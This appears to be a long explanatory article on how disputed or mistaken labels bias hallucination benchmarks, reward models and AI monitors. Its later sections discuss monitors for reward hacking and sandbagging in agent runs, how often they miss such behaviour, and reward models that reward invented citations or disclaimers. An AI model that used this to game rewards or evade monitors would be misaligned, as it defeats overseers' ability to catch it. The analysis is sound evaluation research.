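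The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), finds that across 11 rating tasks and nine models, the usual method can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse. One remedy is to add a "maybe" option for people who find both answers reasonable. In the first version's simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. Although toxicity is a subjective category, the rating form causes the loss of information, so the same loss can occur in technical diagnosis.

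## What do unreliable labels do to benchmarks and reward models?

Once a team has settled its reference labels, it mostly uses them in aggregate, to report how often a model fabricates, compare that rate between models, or train a reward model. Wrong labels sometimes cancel out in these uses and sometimes do disproportionate damage, depending largely on whether annotators err at random or in the same direction.

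### The reported rate and the true rate

Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 answers contain a fabrication. The annotators' sensitivity, the share of real fabrications they mark, is 0.8. Their specificity, the share of sound answers they leave unmarked, is 0.9. They mark 40 of the 50 fabrications, but also 95 of the 950 sound answers. The benchmark therefore reports a fabrication rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 5%. In general:

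observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

A second model that fabricates in 10% of its answers gets a reported rate of 17%. It fabricates twice as often as the first, but its reported rate is only about a quarter higher. The real gap of 5 points shrinks to 3.5 because these labels multiply every difference in rates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. This number, called Youden's J, is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels unrelated to the truth.

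With these labeling error rates, the measured rate of an error is too high if its true rate is below a third and too low if it is above. Most kinds of error are rarer than that, so a benchmark will tend to overstate how common they are. A developer who reads the first model's 135 flagged answers will find no fabrication in 95 of them.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen solved the equation for the true rate:

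true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first model, this gives (0.135 + 0.9 − 1)/0.7 = 0.05. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes the same correction for scores from model judges. A team can estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a smaller set of items that people have labelled, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. If those people disagree about the labels, the corrected figure estimates only how they would have labelled the full set.

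The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the large set as on the small one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to estimate how often different reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. On the labelled set, the classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The paper applied those rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs from two human reviewers, although the labelled set contained no such pairs. It calls this assumption plausible but untested.

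It is hard to estimate the true error rate from a judge that misses most errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for agents that carry out transactions, with a sensitivity of about 0.2. If such a judge flags a defect in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. This range is only a rough guide, because the researchers measured sensitivity per defect pattern rather than per conversation turn. In one part of their data the judge flagged nothing, so no formula can recover the true rate there.

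### Why comparisons are more fragile

Unreliable labels still preserve the ranking of models if J is above zero and the same for every model. But annotators may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's, which can change the ranking. For example, model B might write longer answers than model A, full of true details that annotators can't find in the reference answer, so they wrongly mark more of B's sound answers as errors.

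| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True fabrication rate | 10% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Reported rate | 17% | 23% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 10% | 18.6% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 10% | 5% |

Model B is better than Model A but looks worse. If the team measures the labeling error rates only on A's answers and uses them to correct both models' scores, the correction widens the false gap from 6 points to 8.6, because it divides that gap by J.

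Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in practice. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. The stronger judge's J in mathematics was 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, but in biology it was 0.18 and 0.53. The other judge's J in biology was 0.09 for Gemma's and 0.38 for Qwen's. When J is this low and differs this much between models, using the same error rates for both can confidently rank the wrong model first, as it did in biology.

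In one of Fiedler's simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores. The remedy is to have people label a sample of every model's answers, but this brings back much of the human labeling that the judge was meant to avoid. Even then, a low J makes the corrected figures very uncertain, because the correction also divides the sampling error in the observed rate by J.

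### Three models, five sets of labels

Valjakka and colleagues had one annotator label 900 answers, which lets us see how much the choice of label source matters. Three models answered the same 300 questions, so each model's hallucination rate is based on 300 answers. The rates below follow from the published error counts.

| Source of the labels | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
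| Human annotator | 44.7% | 38.0% | 51.0% |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) | 30.3% | 31.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.4, "not supported by the reference" | 81.0% | 79.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4, "contradicted or false" | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, "contradicted or false" | 44.3% | 35.7% | 52.3% |

ROUGE-L, which scores how much of an answer's wording matches the reference, ranks the three models in the opposite order from the human annotator. Mistral has the most hallucinations according to the annotator and the fewest according to ROUGE-L, even though the researchers used human labels to tune a separate cut-off for each model. ROUGE-L flagged 60% of Gemma's hallucinations but only 47% of Mistral's, and it wrongly flagged fewer of Mistral's sound answers. The three hallucination rates from ROUGE-L are close enough that another 300 questions might reorder them, but they certainly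 don't show the 13-point gap that the annotator found between Gemma and Mistral.

GPT-5.4 had the opposite fault when instructed to flag anything the reference doesn't support. It flagged 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the annotator considered sound. The ranking of the models stayed the same, but a reader would conclude that Mistral almost never gives a sound answer. When instructed to flag only what is contradicted or false, GPT-5.4 flagged answers at rates much closer to the human ones.

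Most of the difference came from the definition. In a separate test with GPT-5-mini, Valjakka and colleagues changed the definition but kept the layout of the instructions, and the label changed on 30% to 34% of the answers. When they changed the layout but kept the definition, the label changed on 4% to 10%. Removing the extra details from answers cut the false-positive rate under the stricter definition from 53% to 23%, so much of the error came from penalising true additions.

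Longer answers still led to more disagreement under the better definition. The three judges that agreed best with the annotator disagreed on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A benchmark that compares a model that gives short answers with one that gives long answers therefore risks the kind of uneven error that made model B look bad.

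### Labels can favour one detector over another

Researchers also use hallucination labels to rank detectors, which are programs that try to spot false answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored six detection methods against ROUGE-L labels and against labels from a model judge, GPT-4o-mini. The score was AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen correct answer, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

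On one set of questions answered by Mistral, a method based on the probability Mistral assigned to its own words scored 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. The abstract reports this as a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score. Divided by the original score, the drop is 31%. Guessing would score 0.5, so the method lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

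The detectors' ranking also changed. On Llama's answers, averaged over three datasets, eRank fell from first to fourth, and semantic entropy, which checks whether repeated answers mean the same thing, rose from third to first. The researchers attribute much of this to answer length. ROUGE-L is sensitive to length, and simple rules based on length did about as well as some elaborate detectors. A detector that mostly measures length can therefore score well by predicting the labels' mistakes.

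The judge's labels are also sometimes wrong. Three people checked 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed. They agreed with about 74% of the judge's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE-L's. Both figures would probably be higher on an ordinary sample.

In other cases, the source of the labels hardly matters. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) scored two detectors on 224 answers, first with labels from Claude Sonnet 4 and then with labels from Claude Opus 4. With the Opus labels, each detector's AUROC was about 0.01 higher, and the same detector stayed ahead. This suggests that small differences between labellers do little harm, but the two models are closely related and may well share their larger mistakes.

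Benchmark builders can try to avoid unreliable labels by planting errors in known places, but a detector that does well on planted errors can do much worse on natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reached an F1 of 99.6% on a benchmark of hallucinations that a model had produced on request, but only 66% to 69% on benchmarks of natural ones. The planted labels can also be wrong, because a model may fail to hallucinate when asked and the supposedly sound answers may contain natural errors.

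### How high can a perfect system score?

If 5% of a benchmark's yes/no labels are wrong, a system that makes no mistakes scores 95%. Based on the earlier estimate from human agreement, around 45 of the 900 hallucination labels (5%) are wrong, so a detector that scored 98% on them would have to be reproducing some of the annotator's mistakes.

Wrong labels also hide progress among the most accurate systems. If two systems err on 3% and 1% of items, and 5% of the labels are wrong at random, the benchmark shows error rates of 7.7% and 5.9%. The first system makes three times as many mistakes as the second, but its measured error rate is only about 1.3 times as high.

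When items are disputed, the ceiling depends on how the team chose the reference labels. Suppose annotators are unanimous on 80% of the items and split six to four on the rest, like the ten people who labelled the town example. If each reference label comes from one annotator picked at random, the best strategy is always to predict the more common label, and the highest expected score is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92

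A majority vote among many annotators removes this limit for a system that predicts the majority answer. But the vote lowers the score of a system that gives the other defensible answer. If the system does so on every disputed item, it can score at most 80%.

A system can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, so agreement between annotators is too low a ceiling, though people sometimes use it as one. If two annotators are each right on 90% of yes/no items and their mistakes are independent, they agree with each other on only 82% of items, but a perfect system would agree with either of them on 90%.

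A judge that errs mostly in one direction can lower the highest score a model can reach, even when the judge's overall agreement with humans is high. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. It missed fewer than 1 in 200 wrong answers but marked 8.5% of the right ones as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incompletely phrased. A model that answered every question correctly in a similar style would score about 91.5%. A model that hedged more could score even lower without making more errors.

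Faulty reference labels can make a better model look worse. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for questions about images that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger model from the same family got wrong. In some of these cases, the reference answer could be wrong and the larger model right, so three of the researchers independently judged 127 of the apparent failures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.65. The majority judged 84.3% to be real errors and attributed the other 15.7% to bad or ambiguous reference labels.

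Most of the failures were real, but roughly one in six was due to a fault in the benchmark (95% interval about 9% to 22%). That share doesn't apply to the benchmarks as a whole, because choosing questions that a larger model failed will tend to concentrate the faulty ones. Many of the faults were in one benchmark, MME, which was already known to have labelling problems. Model judges attributed failures to the labels much less often. GPT-5.4 did so for 2.6% of a larger sample and Claude Opus 4.6 for 10.5%, so a team that relied on GPT-5.4 to audit its benchmark would have left most of these faults in place.

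### Random mistakes in preference data

Reward models usually learn from pairs. Annotators see two responses and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to score responses so that the gap between two scores reflects how often people prefer one to the other. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, if a share p of people prefer the first response, then

reward gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

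Suppose people who judged carefully would prefer an honest answer to a fabricated one 90% of the time. The reward gap between the two answers should then be ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If annotators record the wrong choice 20% of the time, whatever the responses contain, they will record a preference for the honest answer in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. The first term is the preferences for the honest answer that they record correctly, and the second is the preferences for the fabricated one that they record wrongly. The reward model would then learn a gap of ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

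| True preference | Recorded preference | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The better response stays ahead in every row, and would do so at any flip rate below 50%. With enough data, a reward model can therefore learn the right order from quite bad labels. Flips at this rate shrink the lead over an even split to 60% of its original size, so when preferences are close, detecting the same difference takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons (1/0.6²).

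Random flips do more harm to the sizes of the gaps. If 20% of labels are flipped, the learned gap can't exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however strong the true preference is, so serious errors lose more of their penalty than trivial ones. Suppose a fabrication loses 99% of careful comparisons, while each of three small merits, such as a friendlier tone, wins 75%. With the true gaps, the three merits together add 3.30, which is less than the fabrication's penalty of 4.60. With the learned gaps, they add 1.86 and the penalty is 1.35. A reward model that learned these effects separately and added them up would therefore score a response with the fabrication and all three merits above one with neither, although no annotator favoured fabrication.

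A flip rate of 20% is slightly higher than one study suggests. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students compare 720 pairs of responses from a preference dataset published by Anthropic, with two students per pair. Their weighted kappa was 0.40. The two students chose opposite responses for 19% of the pairs, and at least one student had no preference for about 31%, so they disagreed on about 28% of the pairs where both had a preference. If each of those pairs has one better response and the students' mistakes are independent, each student chose the wrong one about 16% of the time.

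But some of that disagreement may not be error, since the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined. The students also rated each response by itself at another time, and Dsouza and Kovatchev inferred a second set of preferences from those ratings. The same student favoured opposite responses in the two formats for 12% of the pairs. The items that caused strong disagreement also mostly differed between formats, with an overlap of only 0.25. Few pairs seem inherently ambiguous, and where annotators disagree depends a lot on the format.

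Discarding disputed pairs is therefore a risky way to clean preference data. Dropping the most disputed pairs, about 13% of the data, raised kappa from 0.40 to 0.64, but removing disagreements always raises agreement. The same rule would have discarded mostly different pairs if the other format had been used. The rule also keeps every pair on which both annotators made the same mistake.

### Mistakes in the same direction

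Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers noticed only about 9% of the factual errors in confidently worded answers. Suppose annotators compare an honest "I found no figure" with a confident invention, and notice the invention 10% of the time. When they notice, 90% prefer the honest answer. When they don't, only 20% do, because the other answer seems more helpful. The honest answer then wins

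0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%

of the comparisons, and the learned gap is −0.99. The reward model now pays for fabrication. With these preferences, annotators would have to notice more than 43% of the inventions before the honest answer came out ahead.

More data reduces the uncertainty but doesn't correct the preference for the wrong answer. The 95% interval for the share of comparisons the honest answer wins runs from about 18% to 36% with 100 comparisons, and from 26% to 28% with 10,000. Adding annotators from the same pool doesn't help either. The team needs different evidence, and one way to get it is to show annotators the empty search result next to the answer.

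### Does it help to name the error?

A preference between two answers doesn't show what the annotator objected to. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu and colleagues (2023) had people mark the errors in long answers instead. They trained separate reward models for irrelevant or repetitive text, for factual errors and for missing information, then combined the scores. The resulting model made fewer factual errors than one trained on overall preferences. With this kind of feedback, training can target the sentences that contain errors, and developers can decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error.

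People often disagree about what kind of error a model made, but this affects training only to the extent that the penalties differ. Suppose the penalty is 3 points for a fabrication and 1 for a reasoning slip, and annotators mislabel 20% of fabrications as slips and 10% of slips as fabrications. The average penalty becomes 2.6 for a fabrication and 1.2 for a slip. If both penalties were 2 points, the confusion would have no effect. An error that nobody notices gets no penalty under either scheme, so a team that trains on error labels should usually worry more about missed errors than about confused categories.

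Separate labels don't remove a shared bias either: Hosking and colleagues had asked their crowd workers specifically about factual errors.

Small error rates also compound when annotators label each reasoning step. If they wrongly reject 5% of correct steps, a correct ten-step solution passes every step only 60% of the time, and a correct twenty-step solution 36%. A reward model that learned from these labels to require every step to pass would favour short solutions over careful ones. Labels that put an error at the wrong step also train the model incorrectly. When labellers stop at the first bad step, as they did for most of PRM800K, a label that comes one step late marks the real error as correct. Such mistakes are probably common on hard problems, since annotators in the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues often chose neighbouring steps.

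A rubric divides a judgement into a list of yes/no questions about a response, and the reward is the number of criteria the grader marks as met. Independent mistakes partly cancel out across the list. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of such judgements, which would correspond to an error rate of about 13% each if every question had one right answer. At that rate, a response that truly meets eight of ten criteria would score 7.2 on average, and one that meets six would score 5.7. The worse response would score higher in roughly one comparison out of ten, and the two would tie in about one out of six.

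That noise is tolerable when training on many responses. A misreading that graders share is much less tolerable. If they accept any disclaimer as "admits uncertainty", a model can earn that point on every response by adding one, and training will teach it to do so.

### When training tolerates noise

Models can learn well from messy labels, as developers often point out. The arithmetic above makes it fairly clear that this requires mistakes that are unrelated to the content of the responses, more correct labels than wrong ones, and enough data. It also helps if the developer only needs to know which of two responses is better, not by how much.

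Chen and colleagues tested the first of these conditions on hallucination detectors, using a new dataset with several sets of deliberately corrupted training labels. Detection suffered significantly when the corruption depended on the answer, but not when it was random. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study of text classification that found the same pattern. In that study, BERT, an older language model, was robust to random label mistakes but not to mistakes that depended on the text, and methods for handling noisy labels sometimes made the results worse.

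Human mistakes are seldom random. Annotators miss errors more often in confident, long or technical answers, and model judges penalise hedged answers and true details that the reference answer leaves out. A detector or reward model can learn these patterns because they are regular.

Unlike most detectors, reward models are also used to train another model, which learns to produce responses that they score highly. Suppose 2% of a model's responses contain a feature that the reward model badly overrates, such as an invented citation. The reward model will appear 98% reliable on ordinary responses. But if developers generate 100 responses and keep the highest-scoring one, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 contains the overrated feature. If one does, developers will probably keep it. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many rounds of training.

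A test on randomly chosen responses can't rule out that the model is learning the labels' mistakes. A better check is to have careful annotators, with access to the evidence, compare the responses that score highest after training with those from before training. If the reward keeps rising but these annotators stop seeing any improvement, the model has started to learn those mistakes.

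## Can a monitor be checked against labels that people dispute?

Careful annotators can't read everything a model produces, so developers usually have people label a sample, adjust a model judge or monitor until its labels match the human ones, and let it label the rest. Researchers may then use the judge's labels in further work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses 103 runs of a coding agent, divided into roughly sentence-length pieces. A model judge marked which pieces were hacking, and its F1 against a set of human labels was 0.784. If it flagged about as many pieces as people did, more than one in five of the pieces it flagged are ones that people wouldn't have flagged.

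That mismatch doesn't show how often the judge is wrong, because the human labels contain mistakes too. Suppose 10% of the human yes/no labels are wrong, and the judge differs from the labels on 10% of items. If those are exactly the items people mislabeled, the judge is always right. If people labeled all of those items correctly, the judge is wrong on 20% of items. If the differences are unrelated to the human mistakes, it is wrong on 18%.

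Tuning can make a judge agree much more closely with people, as it did when Beesetty gave the inspector the human reviewers' instructions. But it also passes on any mistake the annotators share. If the annotators follow the codebook that treats correct totals as fabrications, and such totals appear in 3% of answers, a judge tuned to match the annotators will mislabel about 3,000 of the next 100,000 answers.

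### Reading transcripts by hand

*Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed its own results. Nine models had each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. The team first read a selection of failed attempts at ten tasks and noted anything odd, then used programs to measure how common those features were.

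One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". Few annotators would dispute labeling these failures as refusals, and the label mattered because the failures didn't show whether the model could do the tasks.

Other models gave up gradually, which is harder to define. The team had GPT-4.1 read one message at a time and decide whether it contained a given statement or its equivalent, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". This worked more reliably than scanning whole transcripts. The team checked the scans only by reading some of the positive and negative results, and writes that statistical validation would be better.

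The UK AI Security Institute also wants a stricter protocol for reading by hand, with a sampling procedure that puts an upper bound on how common a feature could be across the full set. If readers find no case of a problem in 100 randomly chosen transcripts, the problem could still affect about 3% of the full set, or roughly 190 of the 6,390 transcripts.

### How METR labelled MALT

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, was using monitors to look for reward hacking and sandbagging in its tests, but had no labelled runs to check the monitors against. In 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of them.

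| Part of MALT | Runs | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted behaviour of concern | 171 | Searches and earlier labelling, then human review |
| Prompted behaviour of concern | 1,505 | Instructions to the model, then human review |
| Reviewed benign runs | 1,014 | Human review |
| Presumed benign runs | 8,229 | No thorough review; about 6% of labels probably wrong |

METR does not report how often two reviewers agreed. On the reviewed runs, the best monitors of 2025 reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a threshold that flags 5% of benign runs, about as many as METR could check by hand, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

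The main tests compared each behaviour only with benign runs. A test for reward hacking, for example, left out runs in which the agent had merely given up early. Including such runs lowered the scores, especially for reward hacking. METR thinks a more specific prompt could reduce the problem, but these runs will also occur when a monitor is in ordinary use.

The reward-hacking result also depends on few cases. METR lists 103 unprompted examples, but its published counts show 98 runs, five of which have two reward-hacking labels. If the test used all 98, the 95% interval around the 87% figure is about 80% to 94%.

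According to the same counts, 988 of the 1,014 reviewed benign runs came from Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Only one came from OpenAI's o3, which produced 44 of the 98 reward-hacking runs. The 5% false-alarm rate therefore mostly measures how often the monitors wrongly flag the two Claude models. Fiedler found that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between models, so the false-alarm rate for o3 might be much higher, or lower.

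### A perfect monitor with a 6% false-alarm rate

METR reports monitor scores only for the reviewed runs. About 494 (6%) of the 8,229 presumed benign runs probably contain a behaviour of concern that nobody noticed. If METR had scored monitors on the presumed benign runs instead, a perfect monitor would have flagged every run with such a behaviour, and each flag would have counted as a false alarm.

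That apparent rate of 6% is above the 5% that METR could handle. If a developer raised the threshold until the monitor flagged only 5% of these runs, the monitor would miss a sixth of the real cases. A monitor that actually catches 87% of the cases and flags 5% of honest runs would appear to have a false-alarm rate of almost 10%.

The 6% seems to cover every behaviour that MALT labels. It may come from the reviewed runs by Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, where 65 of 1,053 (6.2%) showed at least one of these behaviours. Only 27 of the 1,053 (2.6%) involved reward hacking, so a perfect monitor for reward hacking alone might appear to raise false alarms on closer to 3% of the runs. Both the 6% and the 3% are uncertain for the unreviewed runs, because all but four of those came from other models.

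### Does an attempt count?

METR labels a run positive if the model attempts the behaviour, whether or not it succeeds, and acknowledges that this "can sometimes be ambiguous or up to interpretation". Requiring success wouldn't necessarily be clearer, because success is hard to define for many of the behaviours.

Suppose the coding agent in the working-days example writes the line that returns 23 for July, then deletes it and reports that it couldn't finish. Under METR's rule, an annotator could reasonably call this an attempt. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for agents that build predictive models from data containing a planted shortcut. Its judges call a run reward hacking only if the submitted solution uses the shortcut or shows the resulting gap between its public and hidden test scores, so a shortcut the agent only explored doesn't count. A monitor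 that flags the deleted line could therefore be right under METR's rule and wrong under *BAITBENCH*'s.

When datasets are combined, a monitor's single score depends on several different labelling rules. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of MALT with ten other public datasets and keeps each source's labels. Quan and colleagues count MALT's "hardcoded solution" runs as reward hacking, whereas METR lists them as miscellaneous and tested its reward-hacking monitors on two other labels. Four strong models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, another collection of agent runs, than on the other sources. Long runs with many tool calls may be harder to judge, but Quan and colleagues point out that the tasks, the mix of behaviours and the method of checking labels also differ, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from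 the labels.

Borderline cases can account for most of a monitor's measured errors. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, a GPT-5 judge missed 16.7% of the reward hacks and flagged 1% of the other runs. All of the misses and most of the false alarms were ambiguous edge cases. If the researchers had defined reward hacking slightly differently, the same judge could have had a very different miss rate.

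*EvilGenie* compares this with METR's evaluation of GPT-5 as an agent, in which the monitor also missed 16.7% of hacks. METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs, so the monitor missed three, and the 95% interval for the miss rate is about 4% to 41%. The rate also covers only hacks that somebody found. METR found a few obvious ones by other methods after the monitors failed to flag them. Any hack that nobody found would count as an honest run that the monitor correctly passed.

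### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), pairs of people agreed with an average kappa of 0.801, while several models agreed with people at kappas of 0.804 to 0.813. These differences are tiny, but Smith and colleagues found a larger difference with their automated scorer. *Judge's Verdict* offers two explanations. The models may filter out individuals' mistakes, or they may follow the majority view and miss distinctions that people have good reasons to make.

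Agreement scores can't separate these explanations. If people are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, two of them agree on 68% of yes/no items, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 80%. The figures are the same if everyone is trying to follow the faulty rule about totals, and people apply it correctly 80% of the time while the judge always does. In that case, the judge is wrong about every correct total.

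A team can find out which explanation is right only if it has some labels from another source, such as a test that runs the agent's code. If no such test exists, a careful adjudicator can review cases without knowing which label came from the judge. The cases should include some on which the judge and the annotators agree, because reviewing only disagreements would miss the mistakes they share.

Adding another judge may not reveal the mistake either. Prasad and colleagues had two models from different companies judge 1,258 runs, and the models agreed on 93.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.87. On 25 difficult runs with clear human labels, each judge matched the human label only 19 times. The published counts imply that five of each judge's six mismatches were on the same runs. If the mismatches were independent, only one or two would be expected to overlap. Either the judges tend to make the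 same mistakes or the human labels for those five runs are wrong. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so the 76% match rate doesn't estimate the judges' overall accuracy.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that among ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, so the ten judges provide roughly as much information as three or four independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, one system seemed significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

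A monitor's weak agreement with people can also mislead. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three model judges score legal reasoning. For comprehensiveness, alpha was 0.41 among the model judges but only 0.09 among the people. The model judges' scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. The researchers conclude that the model judges follow a shared model pattern instead of human judgement.

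But an average of scores from three people who agree so little is a poor standard for testing a judge. If 0.09 is the reliability of one person's scores, the reliability of the average is 3 × 0.09/(1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Even a judge that predicted exactly how people in general would score each case would then have an expected correlation of only about √0.23, or 0.48, with the three-person average. The judges may therefore match human opinion better than the raw correlations suggest.

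### Making the comparison fair

Researchers often measure how often a judge agrees with the annotators' combined label, then compare that score with how often individual annotators agree with each other. This favours the judge, because combining labels removes some of the individual mistakes. Suppose six people each label 80% of the items correctly and make independent mistakes. Any two of them agree on 68% of the items, but each agrees with the majority of the other five on about 77%. A judge that performed just like one of these people would therefore appear to outperform them.

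*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports how well its judge agreed with five experts on whether a model had merely memorised a law. The judge had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts' combined labels and 0.66 to 0.88 with individual experts. The individual figures are the fairer ones to compare with the kappa between pairs of experts, which was 0.62 to 0.88.

Selecting only disputed items distorts the comparison even more. If Mara and Tom gave opposite yes/no labels to 20 traces, their agreement on those traces is zero. Any yes/no judge matches exactly one of them on each trace, so its average agreement with them is 50%, even if it labels at random.

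He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested for both effects in ratings of code summaries, code readability and the messages that describe code changes. To get a human baseline, they compared each person's ratings with the median of the other people's ratings. The best automated judges from the original studies scored below this baseline overall. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo had seemed better than people at judging content, but a person put in the judge's role showed the same apparent advantage.

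### Treating the judge as one more annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this kind of comparison into a yes/no test. It requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator, such as Tom.
2. For each item, check whether the judge or Tom agrees better with the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
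3. Test whether the judge's share of wins and ties is significantly higher than Tom's share minus a margin. The margin reflects the lower cost of a judge, and is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

The expert margin is generous. Suppose Tom is closer to his colleagues on 15 of 100 traces, the judge is closer on 5, and they tie on 80. Counting ties for both, Tom's share is 95% and the judge's is 85%, which is significantly above 75%, Tom's share minus the 20-point expert margin. If the results for the other annotators are similar, the judge fails with the crowd-worker margin but passes with the expert margin, even though Tom was closer three times as often.

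Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible score on their test. A judge that passes is therefore a good substitute for these annotators, but the majority may still be wrong.

The original test works poorly when annotators disagree a lot, and it requires knowing who gave each label. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need to know who gave each label. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the judge's, and recomputes alpha. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%, so an alpha of 0.60 among people, for example, may fall to 0.56.

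With a standard step-by-step prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. About 100 items were often enough. On one collection of photographs with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

But Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge giving random labels could pass the test when alpha among the human labelers was below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Smith and colleagues' online workers, whose kappa was 0.14 when they checked the scorer's findings, would probably fall below that threshold. In such cases, a team needs better human labels before it can test whether a model could replace the labelers.

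### Correcting a monitor with a small human sample

A monitor that makes mistakes can still help estimate how common a behaviour is. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to measure the monitor's average error, then subtracts that error from the monitor's result on a large set. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to work by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023.

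Suppose a monitor flags 900 of 10,000 runs (9%) as reward hacking. People then label another 500 runs, chosen at random, and the monitor labels the same 500.

| | People: hack | People: no hack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor: hack | 20 | 26 | 46 |
| Monitor: no hack | 5 | 449 | 454 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The monitor flags 9.2% of the sample and people flag 5.0%, so the monitor's rate is 4.2 points too high. The corrected rate for the large set is

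9.0% − (9.2% − 5.0%) = 4.8%

A later version of the method decides how much weight to give the monitor. It starts from the people's rate and adds only part of the difference between the monitor's rates on the large set and the sample. With the formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the best weight here is about 0.40:

5.0% + 0.40 × (9.0% − 9.2%) = 4.9%

| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
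|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9.0% | 8.4% to 9.6% |
| 500 human labels alone | 5.0% | 3.1% to 6.9% |
| Simple correction | 4.8% | 2.6% to 7.0% |
| Weighted correction | 4.9% | 3.3% to 6.5% |

The monitor alone gives the narrowest interval and the worst estimate. The simple correction removes the bias, but it is less precise than the human labels alone because this monitor makes many mistakes relative to the number of real hacks. The weighted version is about as precise as 700 human labels, so this monitor saves roughly 200 labels, and a more accurate one would save more.

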